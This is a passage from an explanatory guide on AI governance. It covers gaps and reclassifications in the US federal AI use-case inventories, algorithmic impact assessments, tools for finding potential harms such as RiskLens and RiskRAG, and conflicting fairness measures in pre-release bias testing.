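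An organisation checking its own inventory can avoid much of this trouble by using a random sample of its teams as the second source. Suppose its list has 40 tools. The person who keeps the list picks several teams at random and records every tool they use that meets the inventory's definition. If these teams use 20 such tools and 15 are on the list, the list's estimated coverage is 75%, and the organisation has about 53 tools in total. A sample of 20 is small, so the coverage could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. Tools that many teams use are also more likely both to turn up in the sample and to be on the list, so the number missing is probably higher than the estimate. Even so, the check has found five unlisted tools, and the organisation can ask why nobody reported them.

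### Counting the missing answers

Information can be missing from an entry because nobody supplied it or because the form had no question about it. Das and Guha distinguished these cases by sorting the registers' questions into 23 common fields. Every register included questions about the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the US inventory included one about appeals, and only the US and Dutch registers included any about risks. Most of these registers therefore have no regular place to record a prediction of harm.

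Completion rates are misleading unless readers also know how many fields the form has. Argentina's register was 100% complete across five fields, while the US inventory averaged 54.9% across 21. If every question applied to every use, an average US entry would still contain 11 or 12 answers, compared with five in Argentina. A government could raise its rate by deleting the questions that officials tend to skip.

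Filled fields can also be uninformative. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examines three editions of the federal list. Agencies left 57.6% of required answers about demographic variables blank in 2024 and 34.5% in 2025, but the number of entries that named a variable, such as age or sex, fell from 65 to 36. A checker who counted blanks would have recorded an improvement, even though many answers gave only a general assurance.

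The field on potential impacts is the most important one for comparing predictions with outcomes. In 2025, agencies left it blank in 102 (44.9%) of the entries for deployed high-impact uses, and 94 of those entries were from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some of the completed answers were no more useful. For a CV-screening tool already in use, the Department of Homeland Security wrote only that its impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

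Veterans Affairs later supplied risk-management answers for most of its AI uses and moved the rest to categories that do not require them, according to news coverage that Das and colleagues cite. That improves the record, but an account of potential harms written after months of use is weaker evidence that the department anticipated them than one written before launch.

GAO found similar problems in 2023. Only five of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use they reported, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO's later audit of the IRS found 62 entries with at least one fault each. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, so nobody can check whether they achieved what was intended.

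One faulty entry covered a model that the IRS had built to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units had since begun using it to choose whom to audit for suspected noncompliance. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the goals were similar, but GAO wanted separate entries. Separate entries are better for tracking harm. Even if the model makes the same errors in each unit, those errors affect different taxpayers, and a forecast about the research audits would not cover the people audited by the other two units.

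Correcting entries takes staff time. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025, and its AI governance team said it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff. GAO suggested requiring owners to fill in key fields when they first submit an entry, which takes less work than reviewing every entry later. Officials had preferred to accept partial entries because they feared that some owners would otherwise submit nothing. A sensible compromise is to accept incomplete entries but set a deadline for completing them.

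### Following a system from one edition to the next

Even two complete editions can be hard to compare. The federal inventory had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. To track individual uses across years, Das and colleagues had to work out which entries described the same use, because the 2024 file had no ID numbers and 704 of the 2025 entries lacked one.

They first paired entries within each agency whose titles were identical or nearly so, using the names of bureaus to separate duplicates. They then scored the remaining pairs from 0 to 1:

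score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

An algorithm chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score, and the lead author reviewed those above a threshold. The scores alone would not have been enough to identify matches. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" were the same use and scored 0.51, only slightly higher than the 0.48 for "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which were different uses.

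This produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025, and 150 uses that the researchers could follow through all three editions. They compared those 150 chains with links made directly between 2023 and 2025. The direct links agreed with 143 of the chains and conflicted with one, and the other six had no direct link. This is good evidence that most of the accepted links are right, but not that the researchers found every link. About 800 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025, and the files don't show how many of those uses ended and how many were only renamed.

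In 2024, agencies classed 272 of the linked uses as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 228 of these were in the new high-impact category and 44 (16%) were not. In the study described earlier, Brookings matched a smaller set of entries and found a similar share, 32 of 207 (15%), so the result doesn't seem to depend on one team's matching. Agencies classed 13 uses as high-impact in 2025 that they had not classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024.

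Some of these changes may have been correct, since the definition had changed and an agency may have learned more about a tool, but agencies often didn't explain them. Of the 44 uses, agencies classed 16 as presumed high-impact but found not to be, which requires a written justification. They classed the other 28 as not high-impact, which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of them. The justifications that agencies did give were often generic. The Department of Justice gave the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category. Once a use leaves the high-impact category, its agency no longer has to report on testing, monitoring or appeals.

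In the 2024 edition, both entries for PATTERN, the reoffending tool described earlier, classed it as affecting rights. The entries first conflicted in the 2025 edition, when the Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not, though both described its output as a risk score. The Bureau, which gave the lower rating, runs the prisons and so is closer to the people being scored.

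Agencies also rewrote answers without saying whether the software had changed. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named two risks of its Hurricane Score, which staff use in managing individual cases: false positives and bias. In 2025 it named only false positives and dropped country of origin from the list of demographic features. It had also reported an established process for contesting outcomes in 2024, but in 2025 it said that the law precludes appeals. The department may have fixed the bias or just stopped mentioning it. Someone who checked only the 2025 entry against later outcomes would not know that officials had once named bias as a risk.

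Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over. The comparison is apt, but a government-wide average would have hidden how concentrated the changes were. Across four questions that the same uses had to answer in both years, Justice supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

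### Why reports of growth disagree

Press reports differ on how fast federal AI use grew in 2025 because they start from different versions of the 2024 list. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports growth of 105%, while FedScoop reports nearly 70%. Both use a 2025 total of about 3,600 entries.

Agencies had until 16 December 2024 to submit their lists to the White House budget office, OMB. A day later, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) contained 1,757 entries from 37 agencies. Four submissions were still missing: Justice with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. Adding them brought the total to 2,133 in the updated version of 23 January, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Martorana (2025), in *AI in Action*, an official summary by the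 federal chief information officer, had already announced more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies on 15 January.

| Starting point | Entries in 2024 | Entries in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 file | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| January 2025 file | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| January 2025 file, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The 69% figure is the right one for growth in entries because it includes the late submissions. Without NASA, whose reported jump came from a change in reporting, it is 51%. The choice of file matters even more for the riskiest uses. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025, which is 96% more than the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the December file but only 27% more than the 351 in the January file. The Justice Department's late submission accounts for the entire difference between the December and January counts. "High-impact" and "rights-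 or safety-impacting" are defined differently, so neither percentage measures a real change in risk.

Even 51% does not measure how much more AI the government uses, because some of the growth came from agencies that had not reported before. Government Executive counted 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, against 41 in the January file. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, with seven uses, after publishing none from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. OMB's rules also lower the count by letting an agency report some widely used tools once even if many of its offices use them, so one entry may stand for a handful of users or for thousands.

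### Making changes traceable

Das and colleagues would not have needed to do most of their matching if each use had kept a permanent ID number. They recommend one for every entry, with links to show when an agency renames, moves, splits or merges uses. A number alone is not enough when one use becomes three, as with the IRS audit model. The simplest rule is to give each new use its own number and record which entry it came from.

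They also recommend keeping old answers visible, with dates, instead of replacing them. Whenever a use enters or leaves the high-impact category, the agency should state which office was responsible, what evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. A list of changes to the questions themselves would let readers tell whether an answer changed because the agency's practice changed or because the form did. Blank answers need labels too, since an agency may have ignored the question, still be working on it, no longer have to answer it, or have a legal reason to withhold the answer.

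These measures are much easier to build in at the start than to add later. Canada, which plans to replace its first federal register by the end of 2026, could still carry the old entries forward under permanent numbers. For the benefits office described earlier, a log for entry BEN-014 might look like this, with invented details:

| Date recorded | Change | Reason | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
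| 16 September 2026 | Model L-7 replaced L-6 on 14 September | Supplier ended support for L-6 | The system |
| 14 March 2027 | Head of claims lowered the risk level from high to medium | Caseworkers now read every full file before deciding | How staff use the system |
| 2 June 2027 | Claimants affected each week corrected from 400 to 520 | Earlier count omitted renewals | Only the record |

The system had been affecting the additional 120 people a week all along, but without the last column, a reader might think it had started to in June. Any failure rate the office had calculated from the old figure would be 30% too high.

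## Identifying the harms a system could cause

A water company could keep a complete and accurate inventory entry for its telephone helpline without considering callers who use dialysis machines at home. Tap water that is safe to drink can contain disinfectants that are dangerous in dialysis, so a helpline that tells every caller the water is safe could cause a dialysis user serious injury. Organisations usually look for such harms with a formal impact assessment, which consists mostly of questions. The staff who answer can report only the harms they have thought of, so researchers have also developed ways to find the ones staff overlook.

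### From questions to duties in Canada

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Recent versions of this online questionnaire have 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce harm. Officials state, for example, whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, whether the algorithm will be hard to explain, and whether the department could reverse the effects of a decision. They also rate how strongly decisions will affect people's rights, health and finances, and explain their ratings in writing.

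Riskier answers earn more points, and the raw score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their available points, the raw score falls by 15%. The final score determines the system's impact level, which determines what the department must do.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software may decide without a person |
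| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably short-term and reversible | Software may decide without a person; outside review |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision; outside review; approval by the head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person makes the final decision; more extensive outside review; approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

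Suppose a department assesses software that decides simple benefit claims and gets a raw score of 55%, which is Level III. If it also earns 80% of the mitigation points, its score is cut by 15%, to about 47%. That is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. But the department can earn many of the mitigation points by consulting people and documenting procedures, without evidence that these steps prevent wrong decisions.

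The score also depends on what officials already believe. If nobody in the department realises that the software could overlook a disability, they will rate its effects as mild, and the low rating will reduce the checks that might have revealed the problem. A score of 47% does not mean a 47% chance of harm, and no later event could prove it wrong, because the score is not a prediction. Its main value is that officials must answer the same questions about every system and publish the results, which gives outsiders something specific to challenge.

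Two newer designs cover some matters more fully than the Canadian questionnaire. ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard from 2025, has no scoring formula. It gives guidance on the whole process, including who should approve an assessment and when to repeat it, and it covers foreseeable misuse as well as failures in normal use. The EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment requires organisations using a high-risk system to state how long and how often they will use it, which groups it may harm, and what they will do if harm occurs. The period and frequency of use give a first estimate of exposure.

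The EU duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a CV-scoring tool would not have to do this assessment. For most covered systems, the duty begins in December 2027.

### What one company's teams wrote down

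In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight of its staff. The teams that built the company's recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems answered more than two dozen questions, including what a realistic worst case would be, where performance might vary, and how large a difference between groups should be before they correct it.

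Some of the harms the teams named would have been hard for an outsider to guess. One model made compilations only for artists who had released a minimum number of tracks, so newer musicians lost a chance to be heard. Listeners in countries where the service had just launched could get worse recommendations because the company had little data about them. A fraud check could cancel the subscriptions of genuine customers. No published list of harms matched what the teams wrote, and the teams often found academic categories too vague to act on, even after training.

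Teams also struggled to test for harms they suspected. They lacked measures of harm, baselines to compare them with and thresholds for action. Some had inherited old systems that nobody on the team fully understood. Others could not see how their system combined with those before and after it to produce what a listener saw. The dependency links in a good inventory would reduce this problem. Teams that found a problem often had no time to work on it until the company made such work an official priority.

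The assessments led to changes, including improvements to search and recommendations and less collection of unnecessary data. Ashar and colleagues compared the teams' answers with published lists of harms, but agreement between them is weak evidence that either identified the right harms. The process also did not directly involve listeners or artists who might have been harmed.

### Unfinished assessments in the US government

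The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to have minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including an impact assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the system. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial count by AI Analytics based on OMB's data for 2025, found that agencies reported an established assessment for 37 of 445 high-impact uses and an assessment in progress for 91. They gave no answer for the other 317.

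Many of those 317 were not yet in use, so they did not need an assessment. Das and colleagues' figures for the same inventory imply that about 227 of the 445 uses were deployed. Even if all 37 finished assessments were for deployed uses, only about 16% of deployed uses had one.

The count probably misses late answers, such as those from Veterans Affairs. That department has almost half of all high-impact uses, and by April it had filled in the required fields for the 90 it had deployed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools, which exempted them.

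The FBI had nine deployed high-impact uses of AI, some of which match biometric data or track vehicles. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reporter Weslan Hansen wrote that none of the nine had a completed impact assessment. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, then missed the deadline and still had not published an update by August. The FBI may have finished some assessments since then, but outsiders cannot tell. By August, its approved uses of AI had risen to 139, from 50 in the January list.

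Homeland Security filled in most of its answers in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. The updated inventory also showed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, though the January list had described it as not yet deployed. Any forecast of the tool's harms would now come a year after its use began.

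An agency can also avoid assessments by applying the high-impact label sparingly. Health and Human Services gave it to two of its nearly 450 AI uses and classed both as not yet deployed, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. One use without the label extracts details about the parents of children whom the authorities have separated from their families. The department says the tool only pulls out key facts and is not a principal basis for decisions. Even if so, a missing fact about a parent could delay an official's decision.

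### Harms that are easy to count

A finished assessment can still describe the wrong things. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied impact assessments in other fields and concluded in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that institutions construct "impacts" so that they can evaluate a project. They warn that organisations may define impacts using measures that make sense internally but are far removed from the harms people suffer. The water company might count how many callers hang up or ask for a human, because its phone system already records both. A dialysis patient who believed a wrong answer would do neither, so the company would count the call as a success.

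Metcalf and colleagues say assessors should remember that impacts are constructed for a purpose, define them as closely as possible to the actual harm, and involve affected communities along with several kinds of expert. The streaming company shows why this is difficult, since its teams already had broad descriptions of harm and wanted something they could measure.

A reasonable compromise is to describe the harm first, in words that the person who suffers it would recognise, and then choose a measure. The assessor should also note how the measure could fail to match the harm. For the helpline, the harm is that a patient uses unsafe water. The company can count calls in which a caller mentions dialysis and hears no warning, but that count will miss patients who never mention it.

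### Workshops and scenarios

People who live with a problem often know about harms that a system's designers do not. A dialysis patient would probably raise a need that the water company's engineers might never consider. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) review earlier research and point out that experts' biases can narrow the range of harms they consider, while laypeople may notice everyday consequences.

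To run a useful workshop, an organisation should invite people from each affected group, including some who have had trouble with the existing service, and pay them for their time. It should show them real examples of the system's output, including wrong ones, because few people can say much about an abstract description. For each error, the participants can explain who would notice it, what that person would do next and what they would have lost by then. An engineer should attend to explain which errors are likely. Afterwards, the organisation should send participants the list of harms and ask them for corrections.

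A workshop of a dozen people cannot represent every caller, and those with the most to lose, such as very ill claimants, may be the least able to attend. Participants may also hesitate to criticise an office that decides their benefits, so someone from outside the office should lead the discussion.

Scenario writing reaches more people at lower cost. ECHO uses vignettes, short invented stories about a system that goes wrong. It starts with five sources of bias, such as unrepresentative training data and the use of a tool in a setting it was not designed for. Researchers write a story about each source for each kind of person affected. Human participants and a language model then choose possible harms from a standard list, which includes lost opportunities, privacy violations and stereotyping.

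In a hiring vignette, for example, a CV-scoring tool trained mostly on men's applications might give a qualified woman a score so low that no recruiter sees her CV. Participants might choose lost opportunity as the harm to the applicant and a different harm for the recruiter. The researchers collect the answers in a grid with the people affected in the rows, the biases in the columns and the harms in the cells.

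Tantalaki and colleagues applied the method to hiring and medical diagnosis and found that the links between biases and harms varied with the setting. Their study measured which harms people consider plausible, so the number of participants who chose a harm doesn't show how common it is. The grid is still useful because it connects each harm to a possible cause, so an assessor knows which statistical test to run before release and which part of the development process to fix if the test finds a problem.

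### Learning from past incidents

Reports of past failures have an advantage over imagined scenarios because they describe harm that someone has already suffered. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which also includes controversies. An assessor can search them for systems with a similar purpose, and then for systems that do something similar in another field. For example, a hospital tool that leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes is a useful warning for the benefits office.

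*AI Mismatches*, described earlier, shows how to draw general lessons from such collections. Saxena and colleagues began with 478 harmful cases and merged similar ones to get 261. They added 64 common applications and 449 examples from industry, for a total of 774. They rated each case by how much expertise the task requires and how well a model must perform to be useful, and identified other factors that contributed to harm, such as poor data. They used the results to make seven charts that a team can use to check whether its idea falls in a dangerous area.

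The researchers tried the charts on six case studies and asked for feedback from about 28 academics, data scientists and designers. This assessment, which they presented as preliminary, did not test whether the charts could predict which new projects would cause harm. The case collection deliberately excludes intentional misuse, such as deepfake pornography, so a team would need another source for those harms. Because the researchers merged similar incidents, their totals don't measure how common each harm is.

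### Using language models to suggest harms

A language model can suggest hundreds of possible harms in a few minutes. AHA!, a tool that Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023, creates vignettes that pair common AI failures with the people they might affect. A language model and paid online workers then complete the vignettes. Across five uses of AI, the model and the workers produced 4,113 descriptions of harm, which were more varied together than those from either source alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool revealed harms and affected groups they would not have thought of. Some also worried that it could turn an ethical question into an exercise in processing data.

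Farsight, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, helps developers identify harms while they are still building an application. It compares the developer's prompt for a language model with news reports of AI incidents and displays the most similar ones. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who prototype such applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight, which suggests that they learned from the tool and did not merely copy its list.

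*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from a small set of other cards. The tool it presents is designed for developers who publish models. It finds the cards of similar models and reports of relevant incidents, and a language model then rewrites the risks they describe to suit the new model. It also suggests four likely uses, links risks to them, and ranks a risk higher if it applies to more of those uses or has already caused an incident.

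The researchers tested how well RiskRAG could reproduce the risks listed on popular model cards that already described them well. Drawing on ten similar cards, it found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched one of theirs. If a developer had listed four risks, RiskRAG would typically find three and add another twelve. The researchers read the results for the ten most popular models and judged most of the additional risks relevant, so the existing cards were probably incomplete. But the 75% figure measures agreement with developers, and many of the harms they listed may never have happened.

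Fifty developers then used RiskRAG reports and ordinary model cards to write to a manager about adopting a model for hiring, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. In a larger study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between pairs of models. Developers and designers explained their choices better after reading RiskRAG reports. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about risks in either format, and their confidence fell further with RiskRAG. This drop in confidence may be a good sign. However, the researchers had picked pairs in which neither model was clearly better, so the study could not show whether anyone made a better choice.

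### How RiskLens matches products with incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of finding which past incidents are most worth reading about for a given new product. Its tool draws on 10,443 AI products from the launch website Product Hunt and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, describes every product and incident using the same eight features, each with a fixed set of possible values. One feature is the application domain, which might be healthcare or finance.

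RiskLens then scores each incident for the product:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + 0.503 × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature and 0 if they don't, and each β is that feature's weight. Text similarity measures how close the two descriptions are in meaning. The constant b is the same for every incident, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The five highest-scoring incidents appear first.

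The table applies the published weights to the benefits office's summarising software and two invented incidents. In one, a hospital's language model leaves an allergy out of a patient summary. In the other, a formula at another benefits office wrongly flags claimants for fraud.

| Feature | Weight (β) | Hospital summary | Fraud formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | Match | No match |
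| Application domain | 1.058 | No match | Match |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | No match | Match |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | No match | Match |
| Output type | 0.762 | Match | No match |
| Target user group | 0.650 | No match | Match |
| Model class | 0.632 | Match | No match |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | Match | No match |
| Text similarity (invented) | 0.503 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total before b and σ | | 3.31 | 3.71 |

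The fraud formula ranks higher because it shares the office's setting. But the hospital incident is more informative for someone worried about missing disabilities, because the software there failed in the same way. None of the original eight features describes how a failure happened. After a study with 21 users, Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including "failure mechanism", the vulnerable groups affected and the safeguards present.

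The weights are based on ratings by GPT-4o. The researchers gave it 50,000 product-incident pairs, and it rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether the incident was relevant to the product's context. They averaged the six ratings and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, so that 4 became 0.75. They then adjusted the weights to bring the formula's scores as close as possible to these ratings. Using text similarity alone, without the other features, more than tripled the average squared error.

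In the main test, the researchers compared RiskLens with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by text similarity, using 50 products that were not in the training data. They paired the two methods' top-ranked incidents for each product, then the second-ranked, and so on down to the fifth. Removing pairs with identical incidents left 246. GPT-4o, which was not told which method each incident came from, picked the RiskLens incident in 212 of them (86.2%).

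In one example, the features helped RiskLens find a better warning for a company whose digital wallet stores people's receipts. RiskLens selected a privacy failure in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account information. The simpler method selected a dispute over the images that Adobe had used to train a model.

The researchers also tested the original formula on 150 products collected from November 2024 to June 2026, after the training period. This time they compared only the first choices, and GPT-4o preferred RiskLens for 128 products (85.3%). The mix of products had changed a lot by then, with autonomous agents rising from 1% to 18%. The formula's advantage over the simpler method therefore does not seem to depend on one period's products, though with 150 comparisons the margin of error is about 6 points either way.

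Both percentages come from a language model's judgments of which of two incidents was more relevant. Nobody followed the products to see what went wrong with them, so the percentages don't measure what share of RiskLens's warnings came true. A result of 86.2% would be possible even if none of the 50 products ever harmed anyone. To test RiskLens as a predictor, researchers would have to save its choices when each product launches and later compare them with the harms that occurred.

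Even as a measure of relevance, the result probably overstates how well RiskLens did. GPT-4o supplied the ratings that the formula learned to imitate, and it also judged the comparison. The simpler method was not trained on GPT-4o's preferences, so RiskLens would have had an advantage even if those preferences were poor. As a check, one researcher judged 50 pairs and a second verified the answers. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of the pairs, which suggests that its choices were mostly sensible. Independent judges who knew the products would have provided stronger evidence.

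After adding the 13 new features, the researchers retrained the formula, and GPT-4o preferred it in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%), up from 86.2%. They had also given GPT-4o new criteria based on what users considered important, so the rise could come from the better formula, the new criteria or both.

The 21 users rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens. One said that reading the incident reports made a judgement that began as "a gut feeling" easier to defend. But the study had no comparison group, and people who spend an hour or more thinking about risks may feel better prepared whatever tool they use. The study also did not compare RiskLens with AHA! or Farsight, so an organisation has little evidence for choosing among the three. It could reasonably use one tool that searches past incidents and another that generates scenarios, since each can find harms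 that the other would miss.

### Turning a list of harms into predictions

After a workshop, a search of past incidents and an hour with a language model, an organisation might have 80 possible harms. It should merge the duplicates, record where each one came from, and save a dated copy before the system goes live. Without that copy, nobody can later work out the list's coverage, because staff may add a harm after it happens and remember having expected it. The recorded sources will also let the organisation learn, after a few years, whether its workshops or the language model found more of the harms that mattered.

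Forecasting all 80 harms would take too long. The organisation can choose perhaps ten, prioritising those that are severe or could affect many people, and keep the rest on the list. For each of the ten, somebody should write one sentence that connects the failure, the person affected and the consequence. For example, "Risk to vulnerable customers" could become "The helpline tells a home dialysis patient that the water is safe, and the patient uses it in the machine." If nobody can write such a sentence, the harm is still too vague to forecast.

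The next step is to choose an event to count and estimate how often it will happen. Records from a similar system are the best basis for the estimate, followed by a small trial. If there is neither, the forecaster should say that the number is a guess. The forecast should also include a date, an expected amount of use, and any condition it depends on. Because it is tempting to judge a forecast generously once the results are in, the forecaster should decide before launch which results would count against it, and someone else should do the counting.

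An entry for a new version of the helpline might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Helpline tells a home dialysis patient that the water is safe, and the patient uses it in the machine |
| Source | Workshop with customers, 12 January 2027 |
| What to count | Calls in which the caller mentions dialysis and the helpline neither gives a warning nor transfers the call to a trained person |
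| Forecast | About 1% of such calls, based on a trial with staff playing the callers |
| Date of forecast | 1 February 2027 |
| Period and exposure | 1 March to 29 August 2027; about 20 such calls a week, or 520 in total |
| Condition | Instructions about dialysis stay the same throughout |
| Evidence against the forecast | No failures, or more than ten |
| Known gap | Patients who do not mention dialysis; check calls from customers who have registered a machine |
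| Who checks | Customer safety team, which did not build the helpline or write the forecast |

The limits are based on the forecast failure rate of 1%. At that rate, the company should expect about five failures in 520 calls, with about a 2% chance of more than ten and about a 0.5% chance of none. If the safety team finds 14, the forecast was too low. The team should also ring those 14 callers straight away to warn them and find out whether anyone used the water.

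## Measuring bias before release

An employer that suspects its CV-scoring tool will turn away good female applicants can run the tool on a set of test CVs before using it on real ones, and compare the results for men and women. It first has to decide which groups to compare, what counts as a right answer, which measure to use, where to get the test CVs and how large a gap to accept. Each choice can change the result, so the employer should write them all down before running the test.

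### Setting up a test

The obvious groups to compare are those covered by anti-discrimination law, such as groups defined by sex or race. The employer may add others based on its list of possible harms, such as people returning from a career break. Combinations need testing too. Suppose a tool passes 80% of Black men and White women but only 20% of White men and Black women. With equal numbers in each group, it would pass half of each sex and half of each race, so separate tests of sex and race would show no difference.

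The employer must then decide how to measure who is "qualified". It could use managers' ratings of past hires, but these leave out everyone it rejected. Experienced recruiters could instead rate a sample of old applications, including rejected ones, with the names removed. This takes time, and the recruiters may have their own biases.

Real applications make the most realistic test data. Artificial pairs, such as two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, give the tester more control, because only the name can explain a consistent difference in scores. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in published test sets. Sentences built from templates let researchers vary one detail at a time but lack the variety of ordinary language. Text from Wikipedia or Reddit has that variety but may already contain social biases, so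 it is hard to tell whether a biased result comes from the model or from the test.

The best-known tolerance is the four-fifths rule. US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. The result also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. A tool that passes 98% of women and 99% of men has a ratio of 0.99, yet it rejects women twice as often as men.

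### Why the measures conflict

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool passes. The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, and it does not account for who is qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the tool passes, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it passes. Precision is the share of the people it passes who are qualified.

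Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 300 in group A and 200 in group B are qualified, so the groups' base rates are 30% and 20%. Suppose also that the tool's true positive rate and precision are both 0.6 in each group, so it treats the groups alike by those measures.

In group A, the tool passes 60% of the 300 qualified people, or 180. Those 180 are 60% of everyone it passes, so it passes 300 people, including 120 who are unqualified. Group A has 700 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or 17.1%. In group B, the tool passes 200 people, of whom 120 are qualified and 80 are unqualified. Group B has 800 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is 80/800, or 10%.

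An unqualified applicant from group A is therefore 1.7 times as likely to pass. In hiring, this error benefits the applicant. But if a benefits office used a tool with the same figures to choose claimants for fraud investigations, "qualified" would mean having committed fraud, and the office would investigate innocent people from group A 1.7 times as often.

Other numbers would not remove the problem. Let p be a group's base rate, T the true positive rate and V the precision. In a group of N people, the tool passes T × p × N who are qualified, and for each of them it also passes (1 − V)/V who are not. Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives:

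false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × T × (1 − V)/V

If T and V are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. Here it is 3/7 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so the false positive rates must also differ. A tool that passes any qualified people can avoid this only by passing no unqualified ones. Greater accuracy narrows the gap. If precision and the true positive rate were both 0.9, the false positive rates would be 4.3% for group A and 2.5% for group B.

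The employer can equalise other measures, but something else then becomes unequal. The table shows three possible results for the same applicants, all with a true positive rate of 60%. They illustrate the arithmetic, and a real tool might not be able to achieve all three.

| What is equal | Group | People passed | Selection rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A | 300 | 30% | 60% | 17.1% |
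| | B | 200 | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| False positive rate | A | 250 | 25% | 72% | 10% |
| | B | 200 | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Selection rate | A | 250 | 25% | 72% | 10% |
| | B | 250 | 25% | 48% | 16.3% |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.67 in the first case, which fails the four-fifths rule, and exactly 0.8 in the second, which meets it. In the third case the ratio is 1, but fewer than half of the group B members the tool passes are qualified.

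A dispute of this kind broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool gave higher-risk labels to 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White ones. The developer replied that its labels were about equally precise for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rate of reoffending was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived the formula above to explain why.

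Since no tool can satisfy every measure, the employer has to decide which mistake does the most damage, and to whom. For a hiring tool, the true positive rate is a good first choice, because the main harm is that a qualified person misses out on a job. For fraud investigations, the false positive rate matters more. The selection-rate ratio is useful when nobody trusts the records of who was qualified, or when the base rates themselves reflect past discrimination. Equal rates today may still help or harm a group later, depending on what happens to the people selected.

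### When the recorded outcome is biased

All of these measures except the selection rate treat the recorded outcome as correct, so they cannot reveal bias in that outcome, as with the re-arrest records described earlier.

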